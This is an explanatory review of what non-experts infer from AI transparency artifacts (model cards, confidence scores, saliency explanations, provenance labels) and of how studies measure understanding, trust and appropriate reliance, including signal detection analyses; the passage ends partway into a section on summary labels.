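# What non-experts infer from model cards, confidence scores, explanations and provenance labels for AI

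## What transparency artifacts are and what they are meant to do

A transparency artifact is a document, score, explanation or label that gives people information about an AI system or something it produced. Developers, online platforms and public bodies publish them so that people can judge AI systems for themselves. Many of the intended readers have no training in machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, in which a program derives its rules from examples. To assess whether these readers interpret an artifact correctly, we first need to know what conclusions it supports.

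Suppose someone worried about a mole submits a photograph to a skin-checking service. The screen shows a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11, both out of 100, along with a heat map over the photograph. The map's bright region covers most of the area that a specialist has outlined as the lesion. The person has to decide whether to see a doctor this week, wait, or ignore the result. The numbers come from a panel that Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed lay users in an online experiment, reported in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI).

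Each item on that panel means something narrower than it seems to. The melanoma score is the output of a program that sorts images into two classes, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Nothing on the screen establishes that 98 of every 100 lesions with this score are melanomas. The program learned only from images of melanomas and ordinary moles, so a low score would not rule out another skin cancer. The reliability score measures how closely the photograph resembles the images the program learned from. An 11 means the resemblance is weak, which is a reason to treat the 98 with caution. It does not mean that the 98 has an 11 percent chance of being right or that the mole is harmless. The heat map, which researchers call a saliency map, marks the pixels that most influenced the score, but a score can depend on the right patch of skin and still be wrong. A sensible reader would conclude that the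 software has produced weak evidence about a serious disease and that a doctor should look at the mole.

### A system, an output or an origin

Some artifacts describe a whole system, and the best known of these is the model card, a short structured document on a model's intended use, performance, data and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it after a series of cases in which people discovered a system's errors only once it was in use. In one case, commercial face recognition failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. The proposed card is one or two pages long and has nine sections, with test results for separate groups (by age, sex or skin type, for example) and a list of unsuitable uses modelled on warning labels for food and toys.

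Accuracy claims and general warnings also describe whole systems. The skin classifier, for instance, gives a melanoma a higher score than a mole in about 95 of 100 randomly drawn pairs of test images. That figure summarizes results across many images, so it doesn't show whether the classifier is wrong about this photograph.

Large language models, which underlie chatbots, make it harder to say what "the system" is. Liao and Wortman Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, point out that the company that builds an application is often not the one that trained the model inside it. The application may add a search engine, filters or further models, and a change to any of them can alter how the application behaves. Readers can therefore conclude less about the chatbot on their phone from a card for the underlying model than they might assume.

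Other artifacts concern one output. A confidence score is a number or phrase indicating how likely the output is to be right. An explanation gives reasons for the output or factors that influenced it, as the heat map does. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer. The user may see the full trace or a summary of it.

A provenance label is a notice or signed record of how someone made or edited a picture, video or text. The main technical standard, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It is meant to let creators, publishers and consumers verify where digital content came from and what has happened to it since. By February 2026, C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of the standard.

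| Artifact | What it describes | What a reader may conclude | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A whole model | How the model did on the developer's tests, and which uses the developer had in mind | That it will do as well elsewhere, or inside another product |
| Accuracy claim | A whole system | How often the system was right on a particular set of cases | That this answer has the same chance of being right |
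| Warning | A whole system | That errors of some type occur | That this output contains one, or that it is free of other errors |
| Confidence score | One output | How likely the output is to be right, provided someone has checked such scores against outcomes | That the output is right |
| Explanation | One output | What influenced the output, provided the method captures it faithfully | That the output is right |
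| Reasoning trace | One output | What text the model produced on the way to its answer | That the text records how the model arrived there |
| Provenance label | A piece of content | How someone made or edited the file, as far as the record goes | That the message is true |

In *Trustworthy Algorithms*, a lecture to machine-learning researchers, the statistician David Spiegelhalter (2018) made a related distinction between claims made by a system and claims made about it. The 98 on the screen is a claim by the system, and the figure of 95 pairs in 100 is a claim about it. A person checking a mole with a phone can't test the first, which requires comparing scores with biopsies, or the second, which requires examining how the developer chose the test images and counted the errors.

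### Who the readers are, and what makes them non-experts

The intended audience is wide. Mitchell and colleagues listed AI practitioners, software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a system, and people affected by it who might use the model card to seek a remedy. C2PA's intended users include consumers who check what they are viewing, journalists, publishers, platforms that rank content, and investigators who need footage to be accepted as evidence. Liao and Wortman Vaughan add people who never use the system, such as a public figure concerned about how an AI search engine presents their life.

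It is difficult to write a model card for all of these readers at once. *Interactive Model Cards* (Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues, 2022) describes existing documentation as tailored mainly to people with machine-learning expertise, although analysts without that training increasingly use the models.

A non-expert, in this field, is a person without training in machine learning. A judge or a surgeon can be a non-expert, so the word describes a reader's relation to a particular task, not their general competence. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to any single scale from novice to expert. They distinguish formal knowledge (found in textbooks), instrumental knowledge (how to use the tools) and personal knowledge (lived experience), and they consider how much of each a person has about machine learning, the subject of the data, and the surrounding social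 setting separately.

With the skin panel, for example, a machine-learning engineer can work out what the reliability score measures but cannot tell a melanoma from a mole. A dermatologist may misread the score without causing harm, because she can examine the skin. The patient has neither kind of training but may be the only one who knows that the mole has doubled in size since spring.

These gaps cause trouble even when work passes from one kind of expert to another. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained their model. The clinician or road-safety manager who receives the list wants to know what would happen if she changed one of those variables. That is a causal question, and a ranking of influence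 on the model's output does not answer it.

### From publication to a caught error

The argument for publishing transparency artifacts assumes that people will see them, understand them, draw the right conclusions about the system or its output, and act on those conclusions. If they do, someone will catch errors that would otherwise have gone through.

Researchers on warnings and public disclosure worked with chains like this well before the current wave of AI. *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) traces a safety warning through attention, comprehension, beliefs and attitudes, motivation and behaviour. Processing can stop at any of these stages. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) covers disclosure that American law requires, such as nutrition labels and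 reports on toxic pollution. Its chain is longer because the disclosing organisation must also notice how the public responds and change what it does.

All of this assumes that the artifact is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and doubted that standard formats would soon prevent misleading cards. Even an accurate artifact can fail at any point along the chain.

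A transparency artifact may never reach its intended reader. *Behind the Feed* (2026), a taxonomy of transparency cues on social media, separates cues in a user's line of sight from those in menus or linked documents. A clear model card on a developer's website could still go unread by everyone who uses the skin checker it describes. For this reason, Fung and colleagues treat time and place as part of a disclosure's design. Los Angeles County, for example, makes restaurants post their hygiene grade in the window, where diners are about to choose.

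Someone who sees the artifact may still not understand it. The sample model card that Mitchell and colleagues wrote for a smile detector includes a "false discovery rate", which is the share of photographs marked as smiling that contain no smile. A reader could easily mistake it for the share of unsmiling faces that the detector gets wrong. Norval and colleagues (2022) warn that too much information can also hinder understanding, so adding detail may not help.

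Understanding an artifact's statement is different from drawing the right conclusion from it, and people often confuse the two. A patient might correctly explain that a reliability score of 11 means the image is unfamiliar, then infer that the mole is probably fine. A newspaper reader might understand that a provenance label traces a photograph to a particular camera with no edits, yet believe a false caption underneath it. Both people could pass a comprehension test on the artifact.

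People may also draw the right conclusion but be unable to act on it. Fung and colleagues point out that an employee can correctly read the label on a hazardous chemical at work but have no other job to go to and no say over which chemicals the employer buys. Similarly, the patient who rightly wants a second opinion may be unable to get an appointment.

People can act on an artifact and still not catch an error. A doctor who reads a general warning and starts to override the software more often will reject some correct outputs along with the wrong ones, and may end up no better off. Fung and colleagues draw the same distinction for policy. A disclosure has effects when it changes behaviour, but it is effective only when the change serves the disclosure's purpose. In their example, a shopper uses the nutrition label to pick biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, although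 the law was meant to reduce heart disease. Some errors also can't be detected from the artifact. Ventura and colleagues deliberately gave every participant one case in which the model was very confident and wrong, and even a careful reading of the score can't reliably expose that kind of error.

A middle link in the chain can also fail without preventing a good outcome. A patient who mistakes the 98 for a 98 percent chance of cancer will go to the doctor, as will one who reads the panel correctly. The doctor may then catch a mistake without having looked at the panel. A good outcome is therefore poor evidence that the artifact produced it, and a study of only one link cannot show that the others held.

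Supporters of disclosure can fairly answer some of these concerns by pointing out that people need not read everything themselves. Environmental groups turn pollution data into factory rankings that residents can search by postcode, and consumer magazines do similar work on product safety. A model card that no patient opens might still protect patients if a journalist or a hospital's purchasing committee reads it well. But the journalist must still see the card, understand it, draw inferences from it and act on them, and the public must then decide whether to believe the journalist. Disclosure is meant to lead to oversight, in which people detect a system's errors and have the power to correct or stop it, but publishing information does not by itself ensure that anyone detects the errors or has that power.

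### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the writing on transparency gives its purpose as "trust", a word that covers at least three different things. The standard way to separate them comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. They define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, what the person does with the system's output, such as accepting or overriding it. Trustworthiness, in their scheme, is the system's actual capability.

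Trust in a system, reliance on it, and whether that reliance is warranted can vary independently. A pilot may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it. An official may accept a risk score she distrusts because her office gives her no practical way to depart from it. Lee and See write that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. So a questionnaire that finds high trust does not establish that people rely on the system, and evidence of trust or reliance does not establish that either is warranted.

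Trust is miscalibrated when it is higher or lower than the system's performance warrants. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene after the automated navigation malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. The corresponding faults in behaviour are overreliance, which means accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance, which means rejecting right ones.

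Some philosophers doubt that "trust" is the right word for people's attitude to AI. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) describes the dispute. On one view, genuine trust ascribes goodwill and moral obligation to whoever receives it, so people only rely on software, expecting that it will probably work. This is a reasonable objection to the language, and a good reason to distrust slogans about "trusted AI". It matters less for experiments, because researchers can ask people what they expect of a system and separately record what they do. Researchers also use the word inconsistently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "actual trust" to mean the system's trustworthiness, which Lee and See would not call trust.

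The separation changes what counts as success for a transparency artifact. If the goal were simply trust, a reassuring heat map would succeed even if the score beneath it was wrong. Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Spiegelhalter passes on a similar principle from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, that organisations should stop trying to increase trust and try to demonstrate trustworthiness.

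Appropriate trust also requires more than being right on average. Lee and See distinguish calibration, the match between trust and capability, from resolution, how finely trust follows differences in capability, and from specificity, whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment or only to the system as a whole. The person with the mole needs to judge how far to trust one particular prediction, but someone with an accurate opinion of the skin checker overall could still trust a prediction with a reliability score of 11 as much as one with a score of 90.

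## How studies measure understanding, trust and reliance

Studies commonly measure six outcomes. Felt understanding is how well people say they understand a system, and tested comprehension is how well they answer questions about it. Rated trust is how much trust they report in a questionnaire. Agreement is how often people go along with the AI, accuracy is how often their final decision is right, and discrimination is whether they accept right outputs more readily than wrong ones. Which outcomes researchers record affects what they can detect. For example, someone who trusts all of a skin checker's predictions equally may not realise it, and may describe its information panel as clear and useful.

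People's reports of how much they rely on an AI system often differ from their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that compared people's ratings of their own reliance with how often they followed the system's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

Experiments that distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice are fairly recent. Raees and Papangelis's review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* covers the 22 papers that met its criteria, out of 729 search results for work published since 2018. Most of the 22 date from 2023 to 2025.

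### Feeling informed and being informed

People's ratings of their own understanding are easy to collect and to raise. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes a test of visualisations that show how an AI system reached its decisions. When the researchers added text written by a language model, people rated both their understanding and their trust higher, and the increase in perceived understanding partly explained the increase in trust. Neither rating shows whether people understood the system better.

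Self-ratings of understanding call for caution because people tend to believe they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this tendency as the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* sets out their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism and read an expert's account.

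Even if the exercise made people more modest, that can't fully explain the overestimate, which was smaller for facts such as national capitals, for film plots and for procedures such as cooking pasta. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce the result. For example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to pair a phone with it, not to learn about radio waves. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another cause, that people feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

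Explanations of an AI system can make people feel they understand it better than they do. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after seeing explanations of its behaviour, but then did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. Because this feeling can grow whether or not people have learned anything, it is weak evidence that they have.

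Testing people is better, though much depends on the questions. Researchers often ask participants to predict a model's output or spot its errors, but *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that success at either doesn't directly establish that a person understood the explanation itself. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested that understanding separately. They gave 200 people explanations of simple models and asked them to judge statements about information the explanation conveyed and statements about information it left out. People most often read too much into the explanations they understood best, and those who did so were more confident than those who recognised the limits. The most misleading explanations would therefore have scored highest on a test that covered only the information conveyed.

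### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Suppose an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Reader A accepts every answer and so makes 80 right decisions. Reader B accepts 70 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, and rejects the rest. B therefore makes 82 right decisions (70 acceptances and 12 rejections). The scores are nearly equal, although B caught 12 errors and A caught none.

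Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to perceive a difference from the inclination to say yes. It needs two rates, from which researchers calculate two measures:

- The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that a person accepts.
- The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of wrong answers that the person accepts.
- Sensitivity is d' = z(H) - z(FA).
- Response bias is c = -(z(H) + z(FA))/2.

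The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about -1. A d' of zero means the person accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. A negative c means the person leans towards accepting answers, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting them.

For Reader B, H is 70/80, or 0.875, and FA is 8/20, or 0.4. The corresponding z values are 1.15 and -0.25, so d' is about 1.4 and c is about -0.45. B distinguishes right answers from wrong ones fairly well and leans towards accepting.

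Reader A's rates are both 1, and z(1) is infinite, so the formulas can't be used, although equal rates still mean no discrimination. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds a half to each count and one to each total. This makes A's rates 80.5/81 and 20.5/21 and gives A a d' of about 0.5, even though A examined nothing. The raw rates are worth checking too, because this apparent skill arises only from there being more right answers than wrong ones.

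Reader C accepts 78 answers chosen at random, of which 62 happen to be right and 16 wrong.

| Reader | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the AI | Right decisions | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80 | None (equal rates) |
| B | 70 | 8 | 78% | 82 | 1.4 |
| C | 62 | 16 | 78% | 66 | -0.1 |

Readers B and C agree with the AI equally often, but only B can tell when it is wrong. A and B agree with it at different rates, but those rates don't show which of them catches errors. A trust questionnaire wouldn't show this either, because all three readers could circle 5 out of 7. Asking how accurate the AI seems may add little, since Ventura and colleagues found that lay people's ratings of trust and accuracy barely differed.

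Equal accuracy can hide a change in behaviour in real experiments too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy and sensitivity (d') did not differ significantly between the groups. But the response criterion (c) was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in the three groups that saw recommendations than in the group that worked alone, meaning that people with recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. In the forensic work that inspired the task, the same shift would mean more false accusations.

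Values of d' from different experiments can measure different abilities. Benk and Miller count a correctly detected theme as a hit, while Reader B scores a hit by accepting a correct AI answer. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, an experiment on image labels by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), people had to separate true claims from false ones.

### Following a change of mind

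The worked example leaves out what Reader B would have answered alone. B may have accepted many of the 70 right answers only because they matched B's own opinion. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, address this by recording a first answer, showing the advice and then recording a final answer. They exclude cases where the first answer and the advice agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does the same, because nobody can tell from such cases whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

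Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, among those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their first answer, among cases where that answer was right and the AI was wrong. Both would be 100 percent for someone who always knew when to switch.

Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. With highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6 to 38.9 percent, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9 to 69.5 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. Participants rated their trust at 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, so a questionnaire alone would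 not have shown the change in behaviour.

People without highlights switched their answers after 29.6 percent of right advice and 28.1 percent of wrong advice, so they seem mainly to have been reluctant to change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues took the fact that these people did not switch after 71.9 percent of wrong advice as a sign that they could recognise it, but the similar switching rates make that doubtful. People with highlights switched after 38.9 percent of right advice and 30.5 percent of wrong advice, which is a modest sign that they could tell the two apart.

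An increase in one ratio can also come with a decrease in the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports higher relative AI reliance for explanations that included examples than for explanations that listed influential features. But people who saw examples had lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. This suggests that people who saw examples were more willing to accept advice, whether good or bad.

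An average score for appropriate reliance can hide how people respond to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

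Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection to analyse switching. When advice contradicts a person's own judgment, following it counts as a hit if the advice is right and a false alarm if it is wrong. Across ten datasets with 41,809 decisions, on tasks ranging from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, people adopted contradictory advice in 34 percent of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means that people only weakly distinguished right advice from wrong and clearly leaned towards rejecting it.

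A tendency to accept or reject AI advice isn't necessarily a mistake. Berger and colleagues show that favoring neither works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that accepting more advice helps when the AI is better. On fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 percent of the time and people working alone were right 51 percent of the time, so people would have done better by accepting more advice, even without getting better at judging it.

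### Where the measures run into trouble

Suppose an AI gets 99 of 100 answers right. Reader A, who accepts every answer, now scores 99. Reader B, with the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, scores about 87, because B rejects about 12 right answers and has only a 60 percent chance of catching the one error. B outscores A only when the AI is right less than about 83 percent of the time. Schemmer and colleagues cite an earlier argument that someone who would be right half the time alone should always rely on automation that is 99 percent reliable. This is hard to dispute on accuracy alone, but A would catch none of the AI's errors, and an accuracy score counts a missed melanoma the same as an unnecessary appointment.

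A highly accurate AI gives researchers few errors to study. If only one answer in 100 is wrong, the share of wrong answers a participant accepts can only be 0 or 100 percent. Researchers often respond by showing more errors than the system would normally make. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was 86 percent accurate, but chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This makes it easier to measure how well participants tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It may also make them warier than they would be of the real system, so acceptance rates from such experiments are a poor predictor of acceptance in everyday use.

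*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a common definition of appropriate reliance, which is agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Fok and Weld report that explanations have rarely achieved this. People who can't check an answer, such as a patient who can't read a skin image, could meet that standard only by luck, unless something on the screen distinguishes sound predictions from unsound ones. Schemmer and colleagues accept that when errors follow no pattern a person can detect, the best policy for performance is to accept everything from an AI that is better than the person on average and nothing from one that is worse. A reader who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate (a d' of zero) may therefore still be following a sensible policy.

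People who cannot solve a problem themselves are useful for testing explanations, because those who can may catch an error without looking at the explanation. For this reason, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave school leavers exam problems that most could not solve.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) examines advice on personal and moral questions, which may have no single right answer. Researchers can still record whether people follow the advice, but without an agreed answer they cannot count hits or false alarms.

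Much of the evidence also comes from people with little at stake. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and 7 used a simulated AI. Schemmer and colleagues paid €5.83 plus 12 cents for each correct decision on 16 reviews, so a participant who got every decision right earned about a euro more than one who guessed. Ventura and colleagues, whose study involved other people's moles, paid £7.20 and offered a £1.50 bonus to the 10% of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy. Larger payments may not solve the problem, since *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites research in which prompting paid workers to consider their peers' responses improved accuracy more than money alone.

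Online experiments show the transparency artifact to every participant, so they can't measure how often people would miss it in ordinary use. Ventura and colleagues also required participants to answer questions about the task correctly before they could begin. Their participants reflected the British population in age, sex and region, but 66 percent had a degree. Sessions are also short. Half of Benk and Miller's participants finished within 35 minutes, which is too little time to show what people do after months with the same tool.

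These limits matter less for comparisons within an experiment. If researchers randomly assign people to two designs and one group discriminates better, the design is a likely cause. The acceptance rates are much less certain to hold in a clinic or at home, where people may be tired, frightened or unable to act on their doubts. Some of the datasets Berger and colleagues used came from dermatologists and experienced endoscopists rather than lay volunteers, but these specialists were also judging cases for a study, with no patient waiting for the result.

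## Model cards and summary labels: what readers understand

People usually open a model card to decide something practical, such as whether the model suits a job or how far to rely on it. They have to infer the answer from the card's test results, descriptions of data and lists of limits.

### What the lines of a card support

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, hosts a card for a language model that classifies English sentences as positive or negative. A company might use the model to sort customer comments. Its developers made it by further training an older model, DistilBERT, on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. The model is much smaller than those behind today's chatbots, but its card has parts found in many others, including intended uses, a test result and a section on risks.

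The model scored 91.3 percent accuracy on the "dev set", 872 sentences held back from training. A reader can conclude that it sorted about nine in ten of these sentences correctly. Developers often check a dev set repeatedly while they adjust a model, so figures from it can be slightly too high. More importantly, the figure doesn't show how well the model would sort complaints to a bank. SST-2 also leaves out neutral sentences, so the figure doesn't cover cases like "My parcel came on Tuesday", which the model has to call either positive or negative.

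The section on risks describes a small experiment in which the card's writers put different country names into a sentence about where a film was shot. The sentence expresses no opinion, but the model gave it a 0.89 probability of being positive when the country was France and 0.08 when it was Afghanistan. A reader can conclude that a country's name may sway the model. The example doesn't show how often this changes the result for real reviews, and it isn't evidence that the model handles religion or sex any better.

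Some cards also break accuracy down by group, and the number of cases in each group matters as much as the percentage. Suppose a table gives 92 percent for sentences that mention military veterans, but the test data contain only 12 such sentences. The model got 11 right, and one more mistake would have cut the figure to 83 percent. Even specialists can miss this. One of the AI experts Crisan and colleagues interviewed thought a model did well on one group, then saw how small the group was and reconsidered.

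Statements about limits are often too vague to support any conclusion. The documentation for DistilBERT described its training data as "fairly neutral", and several of the same experts objected that they couldn't tell what this meant. Many warnings are also copied from other cards. In *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) analysed 450,000 cards on Hugging Face and found that 14 percent mentioned risks. Of those, 96 percent had text identical to another card's. A copied warning may well be true of the new model, especially if both models share a base, but it doesn't show that anyone tested the new one. This matters because readers in a Hugging Face survey ranked the section on bias, risks and limitations second among the parts they would turn to first.

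Good cards have gaps too. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, examined five cards that earlier researchers had praised and five for models trending on Hugging Face. All ten described how developers had trained or tested the model, and six assessed the risks of using it. None explained what affects the model's accuracy, which a reader would need to know to judge whether a test result will hold elsewhere.

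Developers of the largest language models publish system cards, which can run to hundreds of pages and combine capability benchmarks with safety test results. Readers have to work out which tasks each figure covers and whether it applies to the product they use.

### How much non-experts take in

Hospitals use AI models to flag patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At a workshop, 24 people from different parts of healthcare understood an average of 65 percent of the documentation for one such model. Their AI literacy was moderate, averaging about 40 out of 65. They had trouble with jargon, unexplained abbreviations, densely presented data and a lack of context.

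The 65 percent is hard to interpret because it is an average that weights every part of the document equally. A nurse could understand most of the document, including the model's purpose and the source of its data, but not how many alarms were false, which is the information that matters most on a ward.

Crisan and colleagues found that some readers fail earlier, at working out what the model does. They interviewed 20 analysts who used machine-learning models at work but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. Each read an early version of the DistilBERT card while thinking aloud. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did. Four thought it was a general tool for classifying text and couldn't predict that its answers would be "positive" or "negative", and one mistook the training data, a collection of film reviews, for the model. Three of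 those who got it right weren't confident in their answer. Some of the confusion arose because the information was split between two cards, one for the original DistilBERT and one for the version trained on film reviews.

Someone who doesn't know what a model does can't conclude anything useful from its accuracy. A little technical knowledge can also mislead readers. One analyst took "bias" to mean that a model fits its training data too closely, so they thought it had nothing to do with discrimination. Another agreed that unintended uses were important but asked how anyone would know what they were.

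The same analysts then tried an interactive card. It opened with a short summary in plainer language, displayed a warning when a group was too small for a reliable result, and let them type in their own sentences to see how the model classified them. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand, but everyone had seen the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model. The comparison would have been fairer if half had seen the interactive card first. Crisan and colleagues also point out that developers could add many of the features people liked, such as warnings and visual cues, to an ordinary card.

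*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts shorter and longer versions of an AI model card. People thought the longer versions were harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. These are only impressions, but they suggest that a company has a reason to keep its card long even if readers struggle with it.

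The people at the sepsis workshop asked for simpler language, clearer explanations and visual aids, but visual aids may not help. In an online experiment with 293 people, explanations in words of how a weather app and a sleep tracker worked gave people a better understanding than charts did, both by their own judgment and when tested. A chart can still help if its design guides the reader. Bogucka and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues, who found that people understood the standard table of a classifier's right and wrong answers much better when its terms referred to the case at hand and a flow chart showed the order in which to read it.

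Plain language can also mislead. *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience* (Huang, Brooks and Mace, 2024) proposes rewriting cards for people who work on policy. One of its sample descriptions mentions "a honed version" of a model that incorporates human feedback and "computer-rendered examples". Most people can follow this, and Huang and colleagues intend it only as a basis for further questions. But "honed" suggests that the model is better, whereas further training may improve a model at some tasks and make it worse at others. A comprehension test would need to check whether readers make that inference as well as whether they understand the words.

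The cards in these studies were for narrow models, so the results can't be assumed to apply to the system card of a frontier chatbot. Lay readers are unlikely to find a system card of several hundred pages easier to understand than a two-page model card. A good summary at the front might make up for the length, though, and many people will read a journalist's account instead.

### Shorter documents and better emails

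Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page card that describes one use of an AI system, such as face recognition at a supermarket checkout. It lists benefits, risks and ways to reduce those risks, and shows whom each affects. It also shows what data the system collects, how accurate its models are, where to complain and which risk level the system has under the EU's AI Act.

The study compared the card with a longer impact assessment report that had the same content. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people who resembled the US population in age, sex and race. Each participant used the card for one system and the report for another, in random order. The ordinary participants had to write to the organisation that had installed the system, either asking it to remove the system or thanking it, and give their reasons.

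| Result among the 105 ordinary participants | Report | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Usability rating (out of 100) | 49 | 63 |
| Average quality of the email (1 to 5) | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Average number of arguments in the email | 1.57 | 2.34 |
| Average time to read and write | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Share who preferred it | 30% | 70% |

Compliance experts also did better with the card than with the report. Their emails scored 3.59 instead of 2.31, and they finished about two and a half minutes sooner.

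Writing an email is a more demanding test than rating a document, and the two researchers who scored the emails didn't know which document each writer had used. However, they gave high scores to emails that made a clear recommendation and used varied arguments about risks, data, benefits and ways to reduce the risks, which are the card's headings. Someone could score well by copying a point from under each heading without understanding any of them. Participants could also support or oppose the system, so no decision counted as right or wrong. The experiment therefore shows that the card helped people make a case, which is useful to a shopper who wants to complain about face recognition. It doesn't show that they understood the system better or made a better decision about it.

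Some participants, including a developer who found the card "a little simple", suspected that it left things out. That is a sensible reaction to any summary, and people can scan a code on the card to reach the full report.

Rao and colleagues tried to improve the content of model cards as well as their layout. Their tool, RiskRAG, searches existing cards and records of real AI incidents for risks that might apply to a model. A language model then adapts these risks to that particular model and groups them by use, with the most important first and a suggested remedy for each.

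In the first RiskRAG user study, 50 developers each wrote to a manager to ask for approval to use a model in hiring, and 74 percent preferred the RiskRAG report to the risk sections of an ordinary model card. The developers rated the report higher for the range of risks it covered and for its advice on reducing them, but their ratings of how easy the explanations of risk were to understand did not differ significantly between the two. Those ratings were the study's closest measure of comprehension, and they recorded only the developers' opinions.

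A second study included 40 designers and 37 media professionals as well as 38 developers. Participants had to choose between two AI models for a task in the media industry. Rao and colleagues report that RiskRAG led people in all three groups to give better arguments for their choice and to decide more cautiously. Choosing between models comes closer to a real decision, but the added caution helps only if the listed risks are real.

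There is some reason to doubt that all the listed risks apply to the model. When Rao and colleagues tested the search step on popular models, it found about 75 percent of the risks that developers had listed on their own cards, but only about 20 percent of the risks it found matched one that the developers had listed. Rao and colleagues reply that developers' lists are incomplete and that a later step removes risks that don't apply. When they checked ten models by hand, most of the additional risks were relevant. That is reassuring about the method in general, but a reader who sees the list can't tell which risks somebody has observed in this model and which were taken from a similar one.

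### Colours and combined scores

Summary labels simplify more than model cards do, reducing a model to a few grades. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people about labels modelled on the EU's energy labels for household appliances. The labels described two programs that recognise objects in images. They showed grades for each program's accuracy, speed, power consumption and robustness, and an overall score combining those grades.

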